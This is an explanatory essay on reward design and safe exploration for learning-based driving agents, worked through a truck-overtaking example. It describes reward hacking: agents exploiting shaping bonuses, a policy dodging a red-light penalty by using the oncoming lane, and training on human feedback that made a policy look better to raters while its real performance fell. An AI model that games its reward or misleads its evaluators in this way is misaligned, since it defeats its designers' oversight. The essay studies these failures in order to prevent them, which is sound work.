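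Prior knowledge can change what the agent tries, at least early on. Russo and colleagues suggest choosing the starting distributions for Thompson sampling from past data, and a car's designers could do the same with crash records. Even a crude starting belief has a large effect. Suppose the agent knows the penalty for a crash and begins by treating every crash probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. It passes only when the crash probability it draws at random is below one in 5,000, so it makes about six passes in its first 10,000 trips. An agent that uses the same rule but models only travel times and ignores crashes starts passing almost at once. Limits on what the car may try are a separate remedy, which belongs with safe exploration.

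None of these rules helps if the penalty for a crash is too small, because regret measures only the reward the designers specified. With a penalty of 10,000, passing is worth −90 and is the best policy, so every trip behind the truck adds 10 to the regret. A rule close to the limit of Lai and Robbins soon passes on nearly every trip and has about 1,000 head-on crashes in a million trips. Epsilon-greedy keeps making some choices at random and stays behind the truck on 5 per cent of trips, so it has fewer crashes, about 950, but higher regret.

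## Reward designs that make the shortcut a bad choice

If the reward makes passing the best policy, no exploration rule can fix that, so the designers have to change the task. They can penalize danger, limit how much of it is allowed, or let the car learn from people how to value good driving.

### A higher price for a crash

The most direct change is to raise the crash penalty C above 20/p, where p is the probability that a pass ends in a crash. That threshold is 20,000 if one pass in 1,000 ends in a crash, but nobody knows p exactly, and at one in 100,000 it rises to 2 million.

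Designers can set C without guessing p by asking how bad a crash is. Knox and colleagues propose measuring driving rewards in money. Suppose the designers value a second of travel at one cent and a head-on crash at 10 million dollars. C is then a billion, and the car should pass only if fewer than one pass in 50 million ends in a crash. The car still has to estimate p before it can choose, and may need thousands of passes to learn it from experience.

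A single penalty for all crashes also makes a minor bump at low speed count as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed, as Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) point out in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. One formula they review multiplies the penalty by v² + 0.5, where v is the car's speed. With v in metres per second, the penalty for a crash at 25 is 139 times the penalty for a crash at 2.

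They recommend combining the crash penalty with a continuous one for risky driving, for example when the time to collision gets short. This helps because crashes are rare. Suppose one pass in 20 comes within two seconds of a head-on collision. A penalty above 400 for each such near miss outweighs, on average, the 20 seconds saved per pass, and the car has its first near miss after about 20 passes, compared with about 1,000 for its first crash. But a near miss requires another vehicle, so a car that passes on a blind bend gets no penalty if the road happens to be empty.

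### The car that never moves

Raising the penalty brings back the problem of the beginner that learns to stay parked. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens. Its simulated drivers earn 1 point for reaching a goal and lose 0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. A beginner that acts at random hits a road edge far more often than it reaches the goal. Nearly all its feedback is negative, so training makes the actions that came before the penalties, including acceleration, less likely, and the driver freezes. Cornelisse and colleagues recommend enough random exploration early on that the driver sometimes reaches the goal.

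The trained drivers reached the goal 99.81 per cent of the time in 10,000 unfamiliar traffic scenes, with a collision rate of 0.44 per cent. The low collision penalty helps drivers start moving early in training, but it is too low to reflect how much collisions matter on a road. A driver that hits something once and still reaches the goal scores 0.25, more than the 0 it would get for safely staying put.

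They also discuss removing a driver from the scene when it crashes, with no penalty. The driver can't become too pessimistic, because it never receives a negative reward, but it must avoid crashing to collect the goal reward. A crash therefore loses it only that reward. In the truck example, suppose arriving is worth 1 point, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per second. Staying behind the truck is then worth 0.37 and passing safely is worth 0.45, so the car would choose to pass unless the crash rate reached almost one in five.

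Knox and colleagues proposed starting with a small crash penalty and raising it as driving improves. Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *MILER*. They trained a policy in a simulator with reduced penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and jerky driving, and raised the penalties steadily over the first 2 per cent of training, partly to stop the car from settling on standing still. The policy then drove two real vehicles a total of 17.3 kilometres round a test track without human intervention, at up to 33.6 kilometres per hour. The experiment supports the schedule as a way to prevent freezing, but it provides little evidence about oncoming traffic because the other vehicles in the simulator were all stationary.

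*CORAL* (2026), a training method for urban driving, similarly phases in its penalty for running red lights and raises the bonus for reaching the goal with each stage. A crash penalty has to grow at least as fast as such a bonus, or it becomes a weaker deterrent as training goes on.

With any such schedule, the car may learn the shortcut first and have to unlearn it later, as the truck example shows. A beginner that crashes on one trip in ten will prefer driving to sitting out a ten-minute time limit only if C is below about 5,000. The designers can raise C to 20,000 once the car crashes on fewer than one trip in 40, and to a million once it crashes on fewer than one in 2,000. But overtaking the truck is the best policy until C passes 20,000. The car can unlearn the shortcut only if it experiences crashes under the higher penalty, so this training should happen in a simulator.

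Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, draw the crash penalty at random during training and give its value to the car as an input, so the same policy learns to drive under many penalties. The range still has to include a suitable one. At their highest setting, a crash at 20 metres per second deducts 3 points, as much as the car earns from 12 waypoints along its route, and the car also loses whatever it would have earned after the crash.

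### A charge for the oncoming lane

The designers can also penalise the dangerous behaviour itself. If the car loses k extra points for each second in the oncoming lane, a pass without a crash returns −80 − 20k. Any k above 1 makes this worse than −100. The penalty applies to every pass, so a single try is enough for the car to learn not to pass. With k at 2, its first pass returns −120, and it goes back to staying behind trucks without a crash.

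Choosing k carelessly is dangerous. Suppose a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. The car can drive around it, spending 5 seconds in the oncoming lane and finishing the trip in 100 seconds, or wait behind it until the ten-minute limit. The table leaves out the risk of a crash.

| Charge per second | Stay behind truck | Pass truck | Wait behind broken-down vehicle | Go round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
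| 0 | −100 | −80 | −600 | −100 |
| 2 | −100 | −120 | −600 | −110 |
| 50 | −100 | −1,080 | −600 | −350 |
| 200 | −100 | −4,080 | −600 | −1,100 |

A wrong-side penalty between 1 and 100 works in both situations. Above 100, the car waits behind the broken-down vehicle for the rest of the trip. If the crash penalty is small, say 300, the car gets a higher total reward by driving into the vehicle, because the crash ends the trip. Abouelazm and colleagues describe this behaviour for rewards that penalise waiting, following an example from Knox and colleagues.

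Anca Dragan, an AI researcher who worked one day a week at the self-driving company Waymo for six years, gives the rule against crossing double lines as an example of one that is hard to write down. She says that crossing them is technically illegal, at least in California, but that there are times when you want the car to do it (*Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, 2024).

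Even a moderate penalty for each second in the oncoming lane doesn't directly account for how dangerous a pass is. The break-even penalty is the time saved divided by the time spent in that lane. If passing a tractor saves 100 seconds and takes 20, the pass increases the total reward at any penalty below 5, whether the road is a blind bend or a clear straight. The penalty also gives the car a reason to hurry. A faster pass that takes 10 seconds incurs half the penalty of one that takes 20, although it may be more dangerous.

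Knox and colleagues count penalties for overlapping the opposite lane as reward shaping, because the penalties depend on how the car drives and not on the outcome. They warn that reward shaping can backfire when a learning program optimises it hard. But they also list obeying the law among the things a driving reward should measure, and a lane penalty can be a measure of that. In either case, it is a poor substitute for a crash penalty.

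Current research uses lane penalties in several forms. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) subtracts points when a car heads against the direction of its lane, and varies the strength of the penalty during training. Even at its weakest, the penalty for facing directly against traffic is ten times the penalty for time. In the truck example, this means k is at least 10, so saving 20 seconds could never outweigh 20 seconds on the wrong side.

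*Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead withholds the reward for progress and speed whenever the car is not driving in the correct direction. This is gentler when the car meets the broken-down vehicle, because it loses the reward for only a few metres if it goes round, but for the rest of the trip if it waits.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

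Reward shaping often goes wrong because the agent can collect the extra reward again and again. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a program that learns to ride a bicycle to a goal. If it gets a bonus for keeping its balance, it may learn to ride in circles. A robot footballer with a bonus for getting the ball may keep touching it instead of scoring.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that rules this out. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually higher the closer the state is to the goal. On a move from s to s′, the agent receives the extra reward

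F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, the extra rewards over a trip of three steps are

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) = Φ₃ − Φ₀

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. The same happens with discounting, where the total over T steps is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero wherever a trip can end, every trip from s₀ gains −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does on the way.

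In the truck example, let the potential be minus the number of seconds the car normally still needs. It starts at −100, so every trip gains 100 points. Staying behind the truck now returns 0 and passing returns 20. These rewards are easier to learn from, because the car gets credit for each stretch of road as it covers it. But passing still returns 20 points more than staying behind, so it is still the better choice.

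Designers also can't use a potential to penalize driving in the oncoming lane. If they lower the potential by 50 there, the car loses 50 points when it pulls out and gets them back when it pulls in. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general result in terms of action values: shaping with a potential changes the best value of every action in a state by the same amount, −Φ(s), so their order stays the same. The best policy therefore stays the same even when the original reward wrongly favors the shortcut. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of shaping may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

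The guarantee also covers only the policy that is best in the end. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a badly chosen potential can slow learning without limit. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested the effect on small grid worlds, including one crossed by a line of lava with a single gap. The agent sees only nearby squares, and stepping into the lava ends the episode. There, the agent learned faster with a potential based on the shortest open path to the goal than with no shaping. A potential based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit and more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training.

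The deaths happen because the potential must be zero at the end of an episode. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is about −0.5, so a step into the lava raises it to zero and immediately earns about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over the whole episode the agent gains nothing from dying, but early in training, an agent that learns largely from immediate rewards hasn't learned that yet. The truck example has the same problem. If the potential is 50 lower in the oncoming lane and zero after a crash, a head-on collision immediately gives back the 50 points.

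Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a bonus that rewarded progress towards the goal but did not penalize moving away. An agent could earn about 2 points, after discounting, by moving back and forth between two squares forever, compared with at most 1 for reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task.

### Limits instead of prices

The remedies so far all set a price, and a large enough gain can always pay it. A constrained Markov decision process keeps the danger out of the reward and sets a limit on it. Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, write the problem as

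maximise E[G] subject to E[K] ≤ d

where G is the return, K is the total cost over a trip and d is the budget. The cost can be anything the designer wants to limit, such as crashes or seconds in the oncoming lane.

Suppose K is the time in the oncoming lane and d is 5 seconds per trip, enough to get round a broken-down vehicle. The usual way to solve the problem is to turn the limit back into a price and let the computer find it. The agent maximises

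E[G] − λ(E[K] − d)

and after each round of training the program updates the price λ, called the Lagrange multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(E[K] − d))

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for breaking the constraint. It rises while the cost is above the budget and can fall once the policy is cautious enough. In the truck example, λ is a lane charge that is adjusted automatically.

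With α = 0.01 and λ starting at 0, the car passes on every trip and exceeds the limit by 15 seconds, so λ rises by 0.15 per update. After seven updates it is 1.05, and passing no longer increases the car's total reward. The time in the oncoming lane drops to zero, and λ starts falling by 0.05 per update. Once λ is below 1, the car goes back to passing every truck, and λ rises again.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this swinging to the multiplier, which only adds up past violations and so reacts late and then overshoots. The paper's method estimates the disturbances that push the cost off course and corrects for them. It also tightens the budget gradually from the car's current cost level to the real limit, much like a crash penalty that rises with skill. On standard simulated tasks, the method reduced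 the rate of safety violations by up to 74 per cent.

A second problem, which a steadier multiplier doesn't fix, is that the limit applies to an average. The car can meet a limit of 5 seconds per trip in the oncoming lane by spending 20 seconds there on every fourth trip. This is the best policy under the constraint, because each pass saves 20 seconds and the limit allows one pass in four. A limit of one crash per 100,000 trips would likewise allow the car to make the dangerous pass on 1 per cent of its trips. Carrara and colleagues' method produces such mixtures by design. When one action falls below the limit and another exceeds it, the policy picks between them at random.

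A training method can lower the average safety cost and still make the worst cases worse. In *Saute RL* (2022), a simulated car that drives to a series of goals had an average safety cost of 19.9 when trained without constraints, and a cost of at least 68 in the worst 1 per cent of cases. A Lagrangian method with a steadier multiplier reduced the average to 13.7, but the cost in its worst 1 per cent of cases was at least 83. The paper's own method makes the remaining safety budget part of the state, so the agent can take account of how much it has used. Its average cost was 0.2 and its 99th percentile was zero, though it scored slightly lower on the task.

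A running budget suits the lane limit. The car starts each trip with 5 seconds allowed in the oncoming lane, which is enough to go around a broken-down vehicle but not to begin a pass that needs 20. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, compute in advance which actions leave some way to finish within the remaining budget and let the agent choose only among those, so they don't need a multiplier. Their method learns from existing records without new trials, and one of their tests uses historical ship movements. They caution that when outcomes are partly random, subtracting what has been used from the budget no longer guarantees the limit. This applies to crash risk, because most dangerous passes don't end in a crash and so use up none of a crash budget.

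Another approach gives each situation its own multiplier, so the penalty could be high on blind bends and low on clear straights. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes this as an answer to constraints that apply only on average. But a neural network has to estimate all these multipliers, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this makes the swings worse. The network can also assign a high penalty to safe places near a hazard, such as the straight just after a bend. The paper proposes a correction that responds to violations immediately.

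### Rules in strict order

A strict ordering of rules goes further than a limit. The car compares policies by the most important rule first and uses lower rules only to break ties. If "avoid crashes" ranks above "be quick", the car stays behind the truck no matter how much time passing would save.

Applied literally, the rule also keeps the car in the garage, because every trip carries some risk of a crash and parking carries almost none. The designers need a tolerance, such as treating all crash risks below one in a million per trip as equal. They could then use this order:

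1. Keep the crash risk within the tolerance.
2. Reach the destination.
3. Stay out of the oncoming lane.
4. Be quick.

The first rule keeps the car behind the truck, because one pass in 1,000 ends in a crash, far above the tolerated rate. The car goes round a broken-down vehicle if the road is clear enough, because staying behind it would break the second rule. No penalty for using the other lane is necessary. But the third rule keeps the car behind a tractor for an hour, even when the road is empty and straight enough to pass safely, because arriving late still counts as arriving. A fixed order of rules can't express that an hour's delay matters more than a few seconds in the other lane.

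Carrara and colleagues define the best policy as the one with the highest return among those that stay within the budget, with ties going to the policy with the lowest cost. The budget sets how much risk is tolerated, and within that limit the car can freely accept more risk to go faster.

Some current driving rewards come close to putting safety first without a full ordering. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. A collision, or leaving the road by more than half a metre, gives the whole stretch a score of −5, whatever progress the car made. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) rewards progress only if there is no collision, and gives −1 if there is one. The reward includes progress because a planner might otherwise crawl along to avoid crashing.

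Even if a crash cancels the progress made on a trip, the agent may still choose to pass, because it maximises its average reward and the gains from safe trips can outweigh the losses from crashes. Suppose passing safely scores 1, crashing scores −1, and staying behind the truck scores 0.8. If the probability of a crash is p, passing has an expected score of (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, which is higher than 0.8 whenever p is below 0.1.

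### Whether one number can express both safety and speed

Behind the choice between prices and limits is a disagreement over whether a single reward can represent safety and speed at all.

Knox and colleagues base the case for one number on the continuity axiom of utility theory. Applied to a crash, a slow trip and a quick trip, ranked from worst to best, the axiom states that at some probability of a crash, a rational person would be indifferent between the slow trip for certain and a gamble between the other two. By the formula C = 20/p, a person who would accept one crash in 10 million passes to save 20 seconds has set the crash penalty at 200 million. Someone who insists that no saving could justify any risk rejects the axiom, but by the same reasoning should never drive. On this view, a limit with any tolerance above zero implies a crash penalty, and it is better to state that penalty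 explicitly.

Carrara and colleagues object that high rewards can compensate for high penalties in a weighted sum. A car company that fixes the weights can't control which mixture of speed and crashes the best policy will produce. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) uses a small example to show that there may be no weight that produces the right mixture. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below some limit between 0 and 1. Minimising cos x + c sin x instead gives x = π/2 for every weight c below 1, which breaks the limit, and x = 0 for every c above 1, which is more cautious than necessary. The solution to the original problem lies between these two values of x, and no choice of c produces it.

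The lane penalty works the same way. The car passes every truck when the penalty is below 1, passes none when it is above 1, and has no preference when it is exactly 1, so no penalty makes it pass a set fraction of trucks, such as one in four.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) cites a proof that constrained decision processes have no duality gap, meaning that the right multiplier gives the same best value as the constraint. This seems to support using a penalty instead of a constraint, but it is consistent with the truck example. With λ = 1, passing one truck in four is among the best policies, so the multiplier gives the correct value. But passing every truck and passing none are just as good with that multiplier, so it doesn't by itself select the policy that meets the limit.

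Ramirez and colleagues also make a practical argument that doesn't depend on the mathematics. People can check whether a limit such as "5 seconds per trip" is met, and they can see when it is relaxed. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. They accept that penalties are appropriate for negotiable preferences, and that a constraint met in training may be violated on new data.

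A single reward number is enough for a person who has consistent preferences and knows the acceptable risk, as utility theory shows. But designers rarely know the acceptable risk, and a wrong penalty is hard to notice. If the design instead states a limit on driving in the oncoming lane, a regulator can compare that limit with what the car does.

### Rewards learned from people

Designers who can't write the right reward can try to infer it. Dragan describes a general shift in AI from rewards that people write to rewards that programs learn from human feedback.

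Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make demonstrated behaviour the best policy. If human drivers always stay behind trucks on the road in the example, any crash penalty above 20,000 explains their behaviour equally well. On a safer road, where one pass in 10,000 ends in a crash, a car that has inferred a penalty of 50,000 will pass, but one that has inferred a million will not. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) studies this kind of ambiguity and notes that behaviour across several tasks can reduce it. If the same drivers pass trucks where the risk of a crash is one in 10 million, their crash penalty must be below 200 million.

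People can also compare two drives and say which is better. The usual model assumes that they prefer drive A to drive B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(G_B − G_A))

where G is the return under the reward that the program is trying to learn. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer a clip of a quick, safe pass to a clip of the car waiting behind the truck. The model then puts the pass 0.4 points higher. If 99.9 per cent prefer waiting to a clip of a crash, it puts the crash 6.9 points below waiting. A car with this reward would pass until about one pass in 18 ended in a crash. Near-unanimous votes show that a crash is worse, but they can't show that it is thousands of times worse. To learn that, designers would have to ask people about risks as well as about single clips.

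Raters can also misjudge how well a policy performs. Dragan mentions a study of tasks with a known reward, in which training on human feedback made the policy look better to evaluators while its real performance fell. Similarly, a rater who watches a car overtake on a blind bend when no one is coming may see a smooth, quick drive and miss the danger.

Current driving research often uses human data to restrain a written reward rather than replace it. *SPACeR* (2025) takes part of its reward from a model of human driving, because policies that only maximise reward may behave unpredictably around people. In the tests in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), small amounts of human driving data partly made up for training on few maps, but training on more maps helped more. For cars trained on 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human data reduced at-fault collisions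 in simulated traffic from 28.9 to 16.8 per cent, while adding three hours reduced them only to 21.8 per cent. Cars trained on 10,000 maps without any human data had a rate of 3.2 per cent.

*SafeAlign-VLA* (2026) scores a planned path by how close it is to a safe example and how far from a risky one. It adds a reward for progress to keep the car from becoming too cautious, so the learned reward still has to trade speed against safety. *DRIVE* (2025) learns limits from driving data, such as a minimum following distance, and a planner enforces the strict ones. These limits depend on how the recorded drivers behaved, so if they overtook on bends without crashing, the limits may allow the same.

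Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the reward that designers wrote as evidence of what they want in the situations they had in mind. Suppose they wrote −1 per second while working with one-way roads. Adding a large penalty for entering the oncoming lane would have produced the same driving there, so the reward doesn't show whether they care about that lane. On its first two-way road, the car allows for both possibilities and stays behind the truck, because passing would score very badly if the penalty applied.

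This method can also fail. If the designers included two-way roads but forgot the danger, the car will take the missing penalty as a sign that they don't mind it using the oncoming lane. If its list of possible rewards contains nothing about lanes, it has no reason for caution. A cautious car may also wait behind a broken-down vehicle instead of passing it, because under one of the rewards it considers possible, even 5 seconds in the oncoming lane is a disaster.

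## Ways to explore without crashing

Even with a sound crash penalty, a car using the best low-regret rule has about 17 head-on crashes in a million trips while it learns to stay behind the truck. In regret theory this is an excellent result, because each crash counts as one very low return and the next trip begins with an undamaged car.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that low regret only requires the average loss per step to approach zero, so an agent can meet that standard after any number of mistakes, however costly. The usual theory assumes either that no action does permanent damage or that the agent starts afresh with each episode. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, add that some researchers compare the agent only with what it could still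 have achieved after its own mistakes. A wrecked car would get a perfect score from then on by that measure, because no action could improve its outcome.

The 2024 paper instead judges an agent by its chance of never causing a catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. Over T steps that chance is

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

where μₜ is the probability of getting through step t safely if nothing has gone wrong before. Suppose a car's crash risk is 1/2 on its first trip, 1/3 on its second, 1/4 on its third and so on. Over 1,000 trips the average risk is about 0.65 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero. But the chance of completing all 1,000 trips without a crash is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 1,000/1,001, which is one in 1,001.

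An agent that learns only by trying things can't guarantee a good score on this measure. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which until it tries one. Any safe exploration method therefore needs another source of information about danger, such as a simulator, records of human driving or a person in the car.

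### Keeping a way back

A change is irreversible if the agent can't return to where it was before. A crash is irreversible, and it often becomes unavoidable before it happens. Brahmanage and Kumar define a state as unrecoverable if no sequence of future actions can prevent an eventual safety violation. A car that is level with the truck, with an oncoming car two seconds away, may already be in such a state.

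Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turned this idea into a formal rule. Most exploration algorithms assume that the environment is ergodic, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other. A robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly shows how unrealistic this is. Moldovan and Abbeel let the agent explore with a policy π only if there is also a return policy π′ such that

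P(back at home state s₀ | follow π until time T, then π′) ≥ δ

T is the time when someone calls the agent back, and δ is the safety level the designers choose. The probability is an average over all the environments the agent believes it might be in.

For the car, "home" could mean driving safely in its own lane. With δ at 0.999, an outing with one pass just qualifies. With ten passes, the car has only a 99 per cent chance of getting home, so the outing doesn't qualify, although it involves the same states and actions. Moldovan and Abbeel use a similar example to show that designers can't simply label states as safe or unsafe, because the danger also depends on how often the agent visits them.

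The agent also has to know how to get back to safety. Suppose the truck driver may brake or speed up when the car draws level. If the truck brakes, the car should press on, and if the truck speeds up, the car should drop back. An escape exists either way, but the car isn't safe unless it can tell which one it needs.

Deciding whether any policy meets the condition is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm checks a stricter condition that takes less computation. It first finds the best policy for getting back, then explores where the exploration bonus is highest, as long as getting back remains likely enough. In their experiments, which included simulated Martian terrain, it explored better than classical methods.

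*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) used a simulated Mars rover to test separately the two parts of its method, avoiding unsafe ground and planning a safe return. A rover that avoided unsafe ground but didn't plan its return soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. With the full method, the rover explored over 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach and kept out of a crater.

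The weakness of this approach is that it depends on the agent's prior beliefs. A rover can judge a slope from nearby slopes, but a car learns little about the traffic behind a bend from driving on a straight road. If the car's model leaves out head-on crashes, every overtaking manoeuvre will meet the safety condition.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small benchmark for safe exploration. A robot that isn't waterproof has to cross an island, and at every step it receives its distance from the nearest water. It must keep that distance above zero even while it is learning. Rainbow, one of the two standard learning programs they tried, starts with entirely random moves, so nothing keeps the robot out of the water at first. When the robot falls in, the episode ends and the next one starts with a working robot, a second chance that a car on the road wouldn't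 get.

### Making the mistakes in a simulator

A car may need thousands of passes before it experiences a crash, but in a simulator these take only computing time. Sisask et al. cite Gigaflow, a system that learned to drive in simulation by self-play, in which copies of the same policy drive the vehicles. It drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road.

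Moving a policy from a simulator to a real car is difficult because the real car has worse information and different mechanics. *Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of its skill a policy keeps after the move. The policy learned in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, from a perfect overhead map of the surrounding traffic.

| Set-up, all tested in the simulator | Routes completed without a collision or intervention |
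|---|---|
| Perfect map, direct control | 57% |
| Perfect map, controller suited to a real van | 37% |
| Map rebuilt from one camera, van controller, with retraining | 27% |
| Map rebuilt from one camera, no adaptation | 20% |

The tests covered only ten routes, but the direction of the results is clear. The retrained policy drove a real van, with a safety driver aboard and a speed cap of 15 kilometres per hour, and completed between 75 and 90 per cent of its trials in three simple situations.

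The camera map would be useless for overtaking because it covers only about 20 metres of road ahead and rarely puts other vehicles in exactly the right place. Two cars driving towards each other, each at 25 metres per second, close a 20-metre gap in 0.4 seconds.

Designers can prepare a policy for unfamiliar vehicle mechanics by varying the mechanics during training. Sisask et al. randomly changed the strength of each simulated car's steering and acceleration by up to 10 per cent and hid the change from the policy. Without this variation, their policies made no meaningful progress when moved to the CARLA simulator. Some differences between simulation and the real world remain. In *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* (2026), a small vehicle with a top speed of 0.3 metres per second avoided every collision in a real corridor but strayed further sideways than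 it had in the simulator, an error that can take a car over the centre line of a two-way road.

More practice on the real machine can correct errors left over from training in a simulator. In *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026), a simulator-trained car overshot its goal at first, but reached it faster and more precisely after 20 real-world trials. Those trials are still exploration, so they bring back some of the danger the simulator was meant to remove.

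A more accurate simulator won't correct a faulty reward. Sisask et al. inspected 110 red-light violations that their policy committed in CARLA. About 84 per cent arose because the two simulators define the offence differently. In the other 16 per cent, the car used the oncoming lane to drive round the stop line, which covered only the lane entering the junction. The training reward penalised crossing that line on red, so the detour incurred no penalty.

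Other drivers may be the hardest part to simulate. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, cars trained purely by self-play collided in 1.0 per cent of scenes when driving among copies of themselves and in 2.7 per cent when driving among recorded human traffic. Rewarding a car for reaching its destination safely doesn't teach it the local conventions, and the paper notes that it may learn to arrive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road.

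### Learning from human drivers

That paper's remedy is to penalise the policy for departing from human behaviour. The researchers first train a model to copy human drivers, then freeze it and train the driving policy to minimise

L(π) + λ E[KL(τ(·|o) ‖ π(·|o))]

L(π) is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, which falls as the policy earns more reward. For each observation o, τ gives the human model's probability of choosing each action, and π gives the policy's. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also used in the bandit theory, and measures how far apart τ and π are. E averages over the situations that the policy itself gets into, and λ sets how strongly departures from the human model are penalized.

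With between 30 minutes and three hours of human data, the rate of at-fault collisions in recorded traffic fell from 2.1 per cent to 0.6 or 0.7 per cent. The share of collisions that were severe, changing the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, fell from 23.3 to 2.0 per cent. The cars also took longer to finish a scene, averaging 64 steps instead of 38. But they left the road slightly more often, and in the 200 hardest scenes their at-fault collision rate was still between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent.

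*SPACeR* reverses the divergence to KL(π ‖ τ), with a larger model of human driving as τ. This version weights each action by how often the policy takes it, so it directly penalizes actions that the policy takes but people rarely do. Drivers trained this way scored 0.741 on a measure of realism, compared with 0.710 for drivers trained without human guidance.

A large enough reward can outweigh either penalty. For a single choice with SPACeR's version of the penalty, the odds of passing are the human odds multiplied by exp(A/β), where A is the advantage of passing and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose people pass the truck at one opportunity in 1,000, and the car's reward ignores crashes, so that A is 20. The car then passes 0.7 per cent of the time when β is 10, 5 per cent when β is 5, and 96 per cent when β is 2.

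Neither method makes early exploration safe, because both train a new policy from scratch in a simulator. A car learning on the road would have to start from the model of the human driver itself. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out that this is much safer than starting with a random policy, but that small differences from the human driver can still be dangerous and that further reinforcement learning can introduce catastrophic behaviour.

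Learning from recorded data alone avoids exploration. The simplest way is imitation, which needs a lot of data. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* reports that an imitation method caused collisions in 12.5 per cent of scenes when trained on 30 minutes of human data and in 1.6 per cent when trained on 52 days. Even the 52-day version collided in 6.1 per cent of scenes when it shared the road with copies of itself, a situation that the human records didn't contain.

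Offline reinforcement learning also uses only records, but tries to find a better policy than the one that produced them. It can't test its estimate of an action that nobody took. Brahmanage and Kumar build on algorithms that learn values only for actions in the records. Their method matched or outperformed earlier ones on standard benchmarks while staying within its safety limits.

A car trained this way can learn only about dangers that appear in its records. If the records contain 300 passes like the one in the truck example, there is a 74 per cent chance that none of them ended in a crash. The algorithm would then estimate that passing carries no risk of a crash, and it can't collect more data to correct the estimate.

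### Blocking dangerous actions

A filter, or shield, checks whether each action the policy proposes is safe and replaces any that isn't. Suppose the car and the oncoming traffic both travel at 25 metres per second. During a 20-second pass they close a gap of 1,000 metres, so the filter blocks the pass unless the car can see at least that much clear road. A more flexible filter could let the car pull out with less clear road, since early in a pass the car can still drop back behind the truck. The filter would then have to keep checking that the car could still either drop back or finish the pass.

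Brahmanage and Kumar's budget check is a filter of this kind. It lets the car take action a in state s only if

Q_C(s, a) ≤ d

where Q_C is the lowest expected cost it can still achieve after that action and d is the remaining budget. The test contains no reward, so the promise of a quicker trip can't loosen it.

The filter can fail if its picture of the road is wrong. If the oncoming car is speeding at 35 metres per second, the pass needs 1,200 metres, but the filter approves it at 1,000. A filter that relied on the 20-metre camera map would have to block every pass or approve some without checking that the road was clear far enough ahead.

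When nobody can write a rule that identifies unsafe actions, a person can judge them instead. In Saunders and colleagues' experiments, a human watched a program learn three Atari games for about four and a half hours and blocked every catastrophic move. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions and take over for the rest of the training. They set its threshold so that it would err toward blocking harmless moves rather than missing catastrophic ones.

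In *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, where the forbidden moves were easy to recognise, the program learned to play well without a catastrophe. In *Road Runner*, the rate of deaths fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000, but deaths continued because the program kept finding situations in which the Blocker was wrong. Saunders and colleagues estimated that some other games would need years of human supervision.

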